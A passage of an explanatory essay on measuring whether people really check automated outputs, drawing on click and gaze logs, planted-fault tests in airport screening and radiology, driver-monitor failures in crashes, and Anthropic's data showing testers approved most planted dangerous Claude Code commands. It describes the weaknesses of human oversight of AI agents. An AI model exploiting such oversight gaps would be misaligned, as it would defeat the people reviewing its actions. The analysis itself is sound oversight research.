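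People who caught the error slowed down when it appeared. In the earlier blocks, when every diagnosis was correct, they had spent about as long on each reading as the people who missed it. Adding timing to the log could therefore help distinguish careful users from inattentive ones after a diagnosis is found to be wrong, but it could not have identified the inattentive users beforehand.

An early failure affected what people opened for longer than it affected the trust they reported. Half of the 88 participants saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In the groups that the researchers followed for longer, trust ratings fell sharply after this failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these participants opened 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0% among people who had not seen a failure. When another wrong diagnosis came at the end,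 two of the 44 participants with an early failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 without one.

The number of correct diagnoses the aid gave before it failed made no clear difference to how many people followed the wrong one. Among people who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. This is slightly the reverse of what one would expect if longer success made people more careless, but with such small groups it could easily be chance. All of this happened within a few hours, while operators in a real control room may work with the same aid for years.

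### Rejecting without reading

The Berlin experiments concentrate on people who accept too much. Recording what people open can also reveal when they accept too little, as it did in an experiment with simulated drones (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023, *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*).

Twenty-eight participants directed drones over a city after a tornado to find survivors and bring them supplies. Each flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight. The system suggested flight paths in sets of two to four, and participants had to click on a path to see it on the map. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. A poor path might lead out of the search area or through smoke that could damage the drone.

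The researchers counted opening a suggestion before deciding as verification, accepting it unread as compliance, and dismissing it unread as rejection. The system presented 841 sets over the four missions, and participants opened 81.1% of them. They accepted 23 sets unread, rejected 96 unread, and ignored most of the rest.

This contradicts the simplifying assumption in the earlier calculations that users who do not check always confirm. Here about four in five unread answers were rejections. An analyst who saw only the button presses and took each rejection for a caught error would have credited the participants with 96 checks they never made.

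This is probably because participants could plot a route themselves, so they lost little by dismissing the suggestions. If they accepted a set without reading it, the system chose one of its paths at random. In the air taxi, however, pressing "agree" clears the warning and keeps the flight going. People who don't check probably press whichever answer saves them trouble, so a designer would need to find out which answer that is before interpreting a count of rejections.

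Hartzler and colleagues treat opening a suggestion as a sign of moderately low trust. They asked participants to keep an on-screen trust rating up to date during the mission, and participants more often accepted suggestions without opening them when their rating was high. But a person with well-founded confidence in the system may still look at a suggested path when it takes one click and a drone is at risk. The researchers suspect that participants opened so many suggestions because they had time to, although doubling the number of drones did not change how they responded.

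After opening the suggestions, participants accepted good paths much more often than poor ones. Only 15 of the 28 said afterwards that they had noticed the quality vary, but those who had not noticed also accepted more of the good paths. A person can take in enough from a display to choose better without being able to describe what they saw. Some people who fail a memory test like the one in Berlin may therefore have made a useful check.

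### Hiring decisions and source links

The steps of a proper check are harder to list for office work, so researchers often measure how much people look at instead. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, gave people an AI dashboard for choosing between job applicants and recorded indicators of how intensively they verified its recommendations. People who scored higher on these indicators chose more suitable applicants. This correlation does not establish that making people open more pages would improve their choices, because conscientious people may both look more and judge better.

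However, the experimenters did vary the instructions, which gives better evidence about what makes people look. People who were told that the system could make errors scored higher on verification than people who received only general information. A reminder that they were responsible for the decision had no such effect. This is a little surprising, because in one of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66. Perhaps people who already feel responsible check more, but telling people that they are responsible changes little. The effect of the error warning agrees with Skitka's finding that explaining the typical errors worked better than ordering people to verify.

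Many AI chat systems attach links to their sources, so researchers can record whether users check them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine such systems, as they stood in July 2025, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The students received no instructions about the links. The researchers recorded how often the students hovered over a link, which often opens a small preview, and how often they clicked through to the source. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 on a five-point scale.

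Ouyang and Narechania suggest that people accepted answers because they sounded plausible. That may well be right, and students opened strikingly few sources given that they had been told to judge accuracy. But some of the questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, had familiar answers, and students who remembered the answer from school could compare it with the one they were given. Students may also have read the names of the sources without moving the cursor, and the researchers acknowledge that cursor movements are an incomplete measure of attention.

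A click rate also depends on the number of references it is divided by. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average. A student who opened the one source that mattered would have checked the whole answer while clicking on only about a tenth of the references. The Berlin list avoids this problem because it specifies which readings matter. Nobody has such a list for most questions people ask a chatbot, and each answer would need a different one.

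People who use AI may use links more often in other settings. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, where the questions were hard and outside participants' own field, those who saw no uncertainty information reported using the links for about half of the questions. Because the study of chat systems had only 12 students, the safest conclusion is that people often leave links unopened even when they are asked to judge accuracy.

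How much opening a source helps a user check an answer depends on the quality of the source. Ouyang and Narechania rated the accuracy of the sources and gave Qwen's an average of 2.27 out of 4, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. Some links in their sample led nowhere or pointed to sources that did not exist. A user who opens a dead link can tell that something is wrong, but a poor source can repeat the error that the user is trying to find.

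### Following the eyes

Clicks don't record what people look at without clicking. In a cockpit, for example, most gauges are always visible, so a pilot can check them with a glance. The Berlin researchers avoided this problem by hiding the readings until people clicked, but that changes the task. A click takes more effort than a glance, so some people who would have glanced at a visible gauge may not bother to uncover a hidden one. An eye tracker can record glances at an ordinary display, including those the person would not remember making.

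NASA studies that the Flight Safety Foundation describes used gaze records to show that pilots sometimes confirm a checklist item without looking at it. Gaze records work well for detecting this because a pilot whose eyes never went near the flap gauge did not read it on that occasion, though they may have known the setting from an earlier glance.

Gaze records are less helpful when people did look at the relevant information. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still misjudged which mode it was in. Victor and colleagues reported in 2018 that some drivers supervising an automated car crashed with their eyes on the hazard and their hands on the wheel. A system that checked for both would not have flagged them. Some drivers may see an obstacle clearly but expect the car to deal with it, and a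 camera would record the same gaze if they had looked at the obstacle without noticing it.

How long people look at information may be more revealing than where they look. Manzey and colleagues cite research by Schriver and colleagues in which expert pilots gave more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and people who did so made more accurate decisions. This matches the slower clicks of the participants who caught the aid's error, and it has the same limitation, because people look longer only when something has failed.

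Researchers need a norm to judge a count of glances against, like the one Bagheri and Jamieson built for their flight simulation. A single confirmation is simpler to judge, because researchers need to know only whether the user looked at each piece of information that could have shown the output to be wrong.

### The most that a trace can establish

If every useful comparison takes place inside the interface, a user cannot have completely checked an output without opening everything necessary. If the log shows that a user did this for 30% of outputs, they completely checked at most 30%, and fewer if they did not take in some of what they opened.

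The number of errors that get through is the same whether an inattentive look counts as a skipped check or a failed one. Suppose a third of the complete openings were inattentive and an attentive check catches 90% of errors. An analyst could count only the attentive openings as checks, making v 20% and d 90%, or count all the complete openings, making v 30% and d 60%. The product is 18% either way, so a confirmation is equally informative. The choice matters when the company decides how to respond, because a user who opens everything without reading it will satisfy any rule that requires more opening.

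Such a rule would also make the log less informative. If the "agree" button stayed grey until the user had opened every necessary reading, the recorded rate would rise to 100%, and the company could no longer tell who wanted to see the readings and who opened them only to reach the button. The Berlin participants who kept clicking through the readings without noticing them were following an instruction to cross-check, even though no button was locked.

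The limit does not hold if people can also check outside the interface. If the same user also checks a tenth of the remaining outputs against a paper chart, complete checks could reach 37% of all outputs. Pilots have more ways to check outside the interface than most people. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on aids that help pilots deal with ice on the wings or tail. The pilots could feel from the aircraft's movement that the aid was wrong. Many followed it anyway, but a pilot who rejected the advice because of that feeling would have made a good check without opening anything.

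Experimenters can keep participants from using most of these other sources by putting everything they need inside the simulation. A company cannot restrict its staff in this way, but it can ask them which other sources they use and add those to the log where possible.

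## Tests with planted faults

In a planted-fault test, a company inserts an error into the system's ordinary outputs, knowing the right answer, and records whether the user rejects it. The test measures whether users catch the error, wherever they look for it, so it accounts for checks that a record of clicks would miss, such as a pilot comparing a GPS warning with the river below.

### What a known answer adds

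Every planted output is wrong, so f is 1 and the share that users reject directly estimates v × d. If the users who rejected 1.35% of ordinary outputs also reject 27% of planted faults, about 5% of the ordinary outputs must be wrong (1.35% divided by 27%), and nearly three quarters of those errors get through. If they reject 90% of planted faults, only 1.5% of the ordinary outputs are wrong, and a tenth of the errors get through.

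The catch rate does not show why faults were missed, however, because skipped checks and failed checks both lower it. Recording where people look during the test can separate the two. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched screens full of Ls and Qs for an occasional T or O. Under ordinary conditions, the students found 68.0% of the targets. They never looked at another 17.8%, which leaves about 14% that they looked at but failed to recognise. If looking at the target counts as a check, v was about 82% and d about 83%. More thorough searching would help only with the targets they never looked at.

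All this assumes that users are as likely to check a planted fault as a genuine error, and as likely to detect it when they do. The company also needs to know how often users reject correct outputs, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that one airport screener never raised an alarm when no test image was present, while another did so 19% of the time. The company can measure these false alarms by planting outputs known to be correct, then consider them alongside the catch rate.

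### False threats in real baggage

Airports have planted faults in ordinary work for decades. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principles of this practice to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was fictional, a message says so, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, a colleague searches the bag. A message also tells screeners when they have missed a fictional threat.

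The screener's decision to let a bag through has the same weakness as the air taxi pilot's "agree", even though the screener isn't confirming a machine's conclusion. The decision looks the same whether the screener searched the image carefully or hardly looked at it.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), in the version that applied in Britain in January 2023, sets out how the tests must run. The software must not give any hint that a fictional threat is coming, and threats must not always appear in the same place. Screeners log in under their own identifiers, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months. For checked baggage, where screeners do not see the luggage, the software can insert an image of a whole bag. The software should then have enough images that nobody is likely to see the same one twice within a year.

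In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the results of these tests predict the detection of real threats. They analysed about 1.2 million tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose hit rate on fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

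So the fictional threats helped to identify which screeners were better at finding real ones, but were less useful for estimating how many real ones got through. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for fictional threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of fictional threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones. Similarly, an airline that used a catch rate from easy planted faults in the formula for v × d would overestimate how often its pilots catch real faults.

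### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested it on radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers.

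The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those seven were visible to someone who expected to find them. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in ordinary work (20% against 27%), although that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and their decisions didn't affect any patients. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the results, since it should have been higher when the patients seemed real. They could not test the higher cancer rate in ordinary practice, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their patients had cancer.

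This is an argument against planting faults often. A company that put an error into one output in five would get results quickly, but it would be measuring users who had come to expect errors.

Tests can also change how people search. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues mixed 50 test screens into 250 ordinary ones and told participants after each test whether they had missed a target. Participants then detected more of the rare targets on the ordinary screens. In a second experiment, which used Ts and Os as targets, participants whose test screens all contained a T got better at finding Ts but not Os. A later experiment suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback.

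An airline that planted only GPS errors might see its pilots catch a growing share of them over a year without getting better at detecting lidar errors. To avoid mistaking this for a general improvement, it could plant several kinds of error, including some it seldom uses.

The improvement may also come with more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram with having one person read it and use the time saved to read extra images that always contain a tumour. The participants were young adults without medical training, and the images were simple and artificial. People found more targets when the extra images were included, but in the more realistic of the two experiments they also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets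 from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. The students in Becker and colleagues' experiments did not raise more false alarms, but their targets were plain letters that were hard to confuse with anything else once seen.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how well people review an AI system's actions. Claude Code is a tool with which Claude writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission first. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

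Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

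With so many testers, chance has little effect on the main figure, and its 95% interval is about 12% to 16%. If that figure applied to real work, an approval would reduce the odds that a command was dangerous by only about a seventh. Some of the 143 testers who refused may not have recognised the danger, since users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in everyday use for various reasons.

There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and even one who read and understood the command could have reasoned, correctly, that a research company would not let a stranger wreck its machines. A developer with a year's work on the same computer has much more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the testers still let most of the commands through. The result does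 not show which influence was stronger.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment while announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default, and a low catch rate for people supported that decision. The company itself described the commands as "clearly dangerous". If many testers could not have recognised the danger even when they read carefully, the problem was d, and asking them to pay more attention would help little. A comparison group could have settled this. If 80% of similar testers, asked whether the same commands were safe, had said no, the 13.6% catch rate would imply that about 17% of the testers in the main study were really reading the prompt.

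The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people no longer reading after dozens of harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different testers, not the same tester early and late. Testers who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, and so may be overrepresented among those who had answered 50. Randomly assigning the command's position beforehand would remove most of this bias, provided the analysis also counted testers who never reached that position.

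The experiment gives strong evidence that people working through a long series of prompts can approve something they ought to refuse, but only weak evidence of how often developers do so when their own work is at risk. A better test would use developers who had agreed in advance to unannounced tests on their own projects, with the software again changing only the text. The experimenters could stop immediately after an approval, as the Berlin researchers did, and ask what the command would have done. Developers who could not answer probably had not read it, while any who answered correctly and said "I assumed it was a test" would confirm the main objection to the study.

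### Too few faults to judge one person

Anthropic's experiment gave each tester only one planted fault, so its results can describe the group but can't show which testers were careful. Ten faults each would still be far too few. If a user catches eight out of ten, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 49% to 94%, so that user may miss half of all errors or very few.

A company that retrained everyone who missed two or more of ten planted faults would retrain about a quarter of the people whose true catch rate was 90%. About one in 18 people with a true rate of 50% would catch eight or more, so a score of eight doesn't rule out a much lower true rate. A test with more faults gives a more precise estimate. If someone catches 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 71% to 87%.

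Gathering that many results can take years. If a pilot answers 20 prompts a day and one in 100 is a planted fault, the company will have 100 results after 500 working days. By then the pilot may have changed habits several times, so the average may not describe any particular period. In the study by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist saw an average of only about eight of the inserted mammograms. They analysed the entire practice as a single reader because they could not control which radiologist saw which case.

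Baggage screeners look at far more images, but even they sometimes see too few fictional threats for a reliable score. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 took 481. The average screener saw 345 fictional threats in half a year.

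More tests will not make individual scores reliable if nearly everyone passes. In the 2005 study, Hofer and Schwaninger correlated the hit rates of 333 cabin-baggage screeners on odd and even days. Even with seven months of results, the correlation was only 0.33, so a screener's score on one set of days poorly predicted their score on the other. Almost all of them had very high hit rates, so their scores differed little. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who had harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' hit rates rose over the four years and their scores became less reliable. Hit rates may have risen because the screeners improved or because they had learned the images.

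For most companies, planted faults work better for comparing displays, shifts or training courses than for comparing employees. If 200 pilots each face five faults, the company gets 1,000 results, which is enough to detect that pilots catch 60% of faults with one display and 75% with another.

### Faults that users recognise

A planted fault may not resemble a real one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. In some, the threat seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray and 8% of images of bags.

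A user who recognises a test can pass it without checking carefully. Suppose someone recognises half of all planted faults at a glance and catches 30% of the rest, the same as their rate for genuine errors. They will catch 65% of planted faults, more than twice their rate for genuine errors. Screeners might even start looking for the flaws that mark a fictional threat instead of looking for real threats, which Riz à Porta and colleagues describe as a possible security problem. The researchers still think the tests serve their purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic.

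One safeguard is to review the faults before using them. In *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the contractor QinetiQ describes checking the quality and consistency of new image sets for British regulators. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more images, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A company testing an AI system could use the system's own past mistakes as planted faults, with the details changed.

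Users can also recognise a test from the way it reaches them. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, mixes samples with known answers into its casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and identified 51 as tests. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* attributes the laboratory's ability to run such tests partly to its case managers, who handle communication between the analysts and whoever requests the work. An analyst who dealt directly with the police could ask a detective about a case that looked like a test.

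The laboratory's count of discovered tests is useful in itself. Any company that plants faults could ask users to report the ones they recognise as tests, then exclude those results, although some users will recognise a test and not report it.

### False data in live work

Each planted fault takes time. A screener who catches a fictional threat has to examine the same bag twice. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was empty when extra targets were common, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. The simplest safeguard is to plant few faults and schedule time for them, because a test that forces staff to skip genuine checks causes the problem it was meant to measure.

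Planted faults can also make a system seem less reliable than it is. Suppose that the air taxi's software wrongly flags GPS in 0.2% of its warnings and the airline makes another 1% false on purpose. A pilot who is never told which warnings were tests will see a system that is wrong six times as often as it is. If checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 0.44%, as in the earlier example, the pilot would start checking warnings that are not worth checking. The airport studies offer little guidance on this, because a projected knife looks like something a passenger packed, not like a defect in the X-ray machine.

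The airline can limit the damage by revealing each planted fault soon after the pilot answers and publishing the system's real error rate separately. But pilots who know about the tests may dismiss a genuine fault as another test. The airline would have to insist that they respond to every apparent fault as if it were real until they receive a message that it was planted.

False data is most dangerous when somebody might act on it. A pilot who accepts a false position from the software could turn the aircraft towards a tower, and one who catches it may spend the next ten seconds on an invented problem while a real one develops. Planted faults are safest when neither accepting nor catching them can do harm. Anthropic changed only the words on the screen. Evans and colleagues gave their mammograms fictitious names and numbers, and kept the radiologists' readings out of official records. At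 an airport, the real bag is still in front of the screener after the test, but Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only in these tests may wrongly assume that a bag is harmless once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat.

Faults planted in a navigation display during flight have no such protection, because the pilot may react to a false position before a message can withdraw it. Airlines would do better to plant those faults in a simulator, even though pilots behave somewhat differently there. A control room could show operators planted faults in recorded data, as long as the display for the live plant stays accurate.

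People can consent to tests without knowing when each will come. The 14 radiologists in Boston gave written consent before the study began, and none of those who read the inserted cases reported recognising one as out of place. Screeners at the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues knew that the software was monitoring their detection. Chen and Howe told participants about the extra images and their purpose, because they thought that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Consent to being tested does not cover every use of the results, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates. Before they agree, staff should know who will see their results, how long the company will keep them, and whether they can lose money or their job for missing a fault. That risk would give them a strong reason to learn what the planted faults look like and to warn one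 another when one appears.

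## Logs from vehicles and AI systems in use

Partly automated cars steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Planting false hazards on a motorway to test whether drivers are doing this would be unsafe, so manufacturers use sensors that monitor the driver throughout the journey. The system treats a slight force on the steering wheel, or a gaze directed at the windscreen, as a sign that the driver is paying attention, because drivers don't press a button to approve what the car does.

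### Sensors that stand in for attention

A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects none for a set time. The sensor does not register where the driver is looking, so someone reading a message can avoid the warning by moving the wheel slightly every so often. The car can also wrongly warn a careful driver who rests both hands on the wheel on a straight road without turning it.

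A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring supervision, because software can use the eyes and head to estimate where the driver is looking. But as the gaze experiments showed, people can look straight at something without taking it in, and some monitors accept very short looks.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford travelling at more than 70 miles per hour at night hit a stationary vehicle. The two crashes killed three people in total. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which allows them to take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Its camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but looking forward for only 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

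In the five seconds before the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB concluded that his glances at the road were too short for him to recognise the stationary car as a hazard.

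In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. The camera's one picture from that time shows her facing forward with her eyes open and a rectangular object in her hand. When investigators later asked another driver to sit in the same model of car and look at a phone held in line with the road, the monitor recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB thinks the Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone, but she was also impaired by substance use and may have looked at the road without responding to it. The gaze record would be the same in both cases.

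The NTSB compares Ford's monitor with what Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, requires for its top ratings.

| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Single look away that leads to a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
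| Phone held in front of the driver | Could be recorded as a look at the road | Detected in specified positions at the wheel |

A monitor that added up short glances away from the road would probably have given the San Antonio driver another warning, though perhaps only a few seconds before the crash. That warning might not have prevented the crash, since he had already received warnings 29 and 8 seconds beforehand and went back to looking at the screen after the later one.

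### What crash records leave out

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found a similar problem with Tesla's Autopilot. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In a group of 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria".

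The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports on 11 crashes from an earlier stage of the investigation. The cars detected the drivers' hands on the wheel, but the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds before the crash. Four of the cars gave no attention warning.

These records show that a driver can satisfy a monitor and still fail to respond to an obvious hazard. Like the rail accident figures, they do not show how common this is, because crash files omit drivers who brake in time. Ford's monitor had the same limitation because it saved gaze data only after a crash, sudden braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking. Thousands of drivers may have glanced between the screen and the road as the San Antonio driver did and arrived safely, leaving no record of where they looked. To learn how well the monitor distinguishes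 attentive drivers from inattentive ones, Ford would need gaze data from a random sample of ordinary journeys and independent evidence of what the drivers noticed.

### What reminders changed

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have recorded ordinary driving. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes several studies, including one in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a torque sensor. It first showed a visual reminder, then added louder and more urgent alarms if the driver did not respond, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

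The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were apparently not moving it enough. They usually responded to the first reminder within about three seconds, often by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but the number that escalated to further alarms fell by 64%. After the first week, drivers responded to the reminders about half a second faster.

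The researchers' own recordings showed that in the ten seconds before and after a reminder, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things. But they had learned how to answer the reminder, and their logged figures improved as they got better at it. A manufacturer that logged only escalations and response times would therefore wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive. With only 14 drivers, the exact percentages may not apply to others, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

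It is harder to tell whether stricter monitoring makes drivers watch the road. In the other IIHS study, 29 people each drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks, and the last group had a version with improved attention reminders. That group was still distracted more than 30% of the time while using the automation. But the researchers had also begun recruiting people who did more highway driving, so they could not isolate the effect of the new reminders.

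Tesla provided a much larger test when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve Autopilot's controls. According to the recall text quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the changes included suspending drivers from Autopilot's steering feature if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for driving. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, and its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) says that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. On the same day, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes since the update and concerns from preliminary tests among the reasons. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers could easily reverse it.

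By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the new software, according to the figures in *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that percentage doesn't measure how their drivers behave. The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update. A manufacturer could get a clearer answer by sending a stricter monitor to a randomly chosen half of its cars first. It would then have to compare how drivers in the two groups responded to the road, because comparing their responses to warnings would repeat the mistake in the escalation log.

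### Checks outside the chat

Conversations with an AI assistant leave a record whether or not anything goes wrong, so these records don't have the bias of crash files. But they cover only what people type into the chat.

In February 2026 Anthropic published its AI Fluency Index, a study of 9,830 conversations, each with several exchanges, that people had with Claude during one week in January. Anthropic started with a list of 24 behaviours that it considers signs of safe and effective use. Software recorded whether 11 of them appeared in each conversation. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, could not be observed this way because they take place outside the chat.

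Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or a similar product in 1,209 of the conversations. Users were less likely in these conversations than in the rest to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), point out missing context (by 5.2 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points). But they gave Claude more direction, for example by clarifying their goal 14.7 points more often.

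Anthropic offers several explanations. People may assume that a polished result is finished. They may be doing work in which facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Or they may check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. If polish is the cause, users are probably checking too little. If the work depends less on facts, they may be checking as much as they should. If they are checking elsewhere, they may be checking these products more than they check ordinary answers.

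Anthropic could help separate these explanations by comparing contracts that Claude had drafted as documents with contracts it had written directly in the chat. If users checked facts less often in the documents, the type of work could not explain the difference, but checks outside the chat still could.

A check made outside the chat is also more likely to show up in the chat log if it finds an error. Suppose Claude makes a spreadsheet and the user compares its totals with bank statements. If the total for March is wrong, the user will probably return to the chat and say so, but a user who finds no errors has no reason to mention the comparison. A company that used complaints to count checks would therefore miss most of the checks made on good work.

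Conversation length also affects the results, because the Index records only whether a behaviour appeared at least once. If a user has a 3% chance of questioning a fact in each message, they will do so at least once in 14% of conversations with five messages and 37% of those with 15. Users can therefore seem more careful in longer conversations even when their habits are the same. This may partly explain one of the Index's strongest results, that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on and refined its answers. It probably does not explain the lower rate of fact-checking when Claude produced documents or code, since users refined the answers more often in those conversations, which probably made them longer.

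### Approved commands and rejected plans

Like the air taxi's warnings, the permission prompts in Claude Code's manual mode require an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Anthropic believes many users approve commands by reflex.

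This may be true, but an approval rate is as ambiguous as the airline's rejection rate. Users would approve 97% of commands if 3% were unacceptable and they caught them all, or if 30% were unacceptable and they caught only a tenth of them. In the second case, users would approve 27 unacceptable commands for every 100 commands.

The experiment with 1,053 testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, doesn't settle the matter either. If everyday users also refused 13.6% of unacceptable commands and never refused an acceptable one, their 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all commands were unacceptable. That seems far too high for a tool that developers use all day. Either users catch a larger share in their own work, or they refuse many commands for other reasons, such as preferring to run a harmless command themselves.

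Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work ahead, about 13 times the rate for commands. So these users do not, as a group, simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But the difference in rates doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans. People have preferences about a plan that they do not have about a routine command, and they may reject a sound plan because they want a different design or have thought of another requirement.

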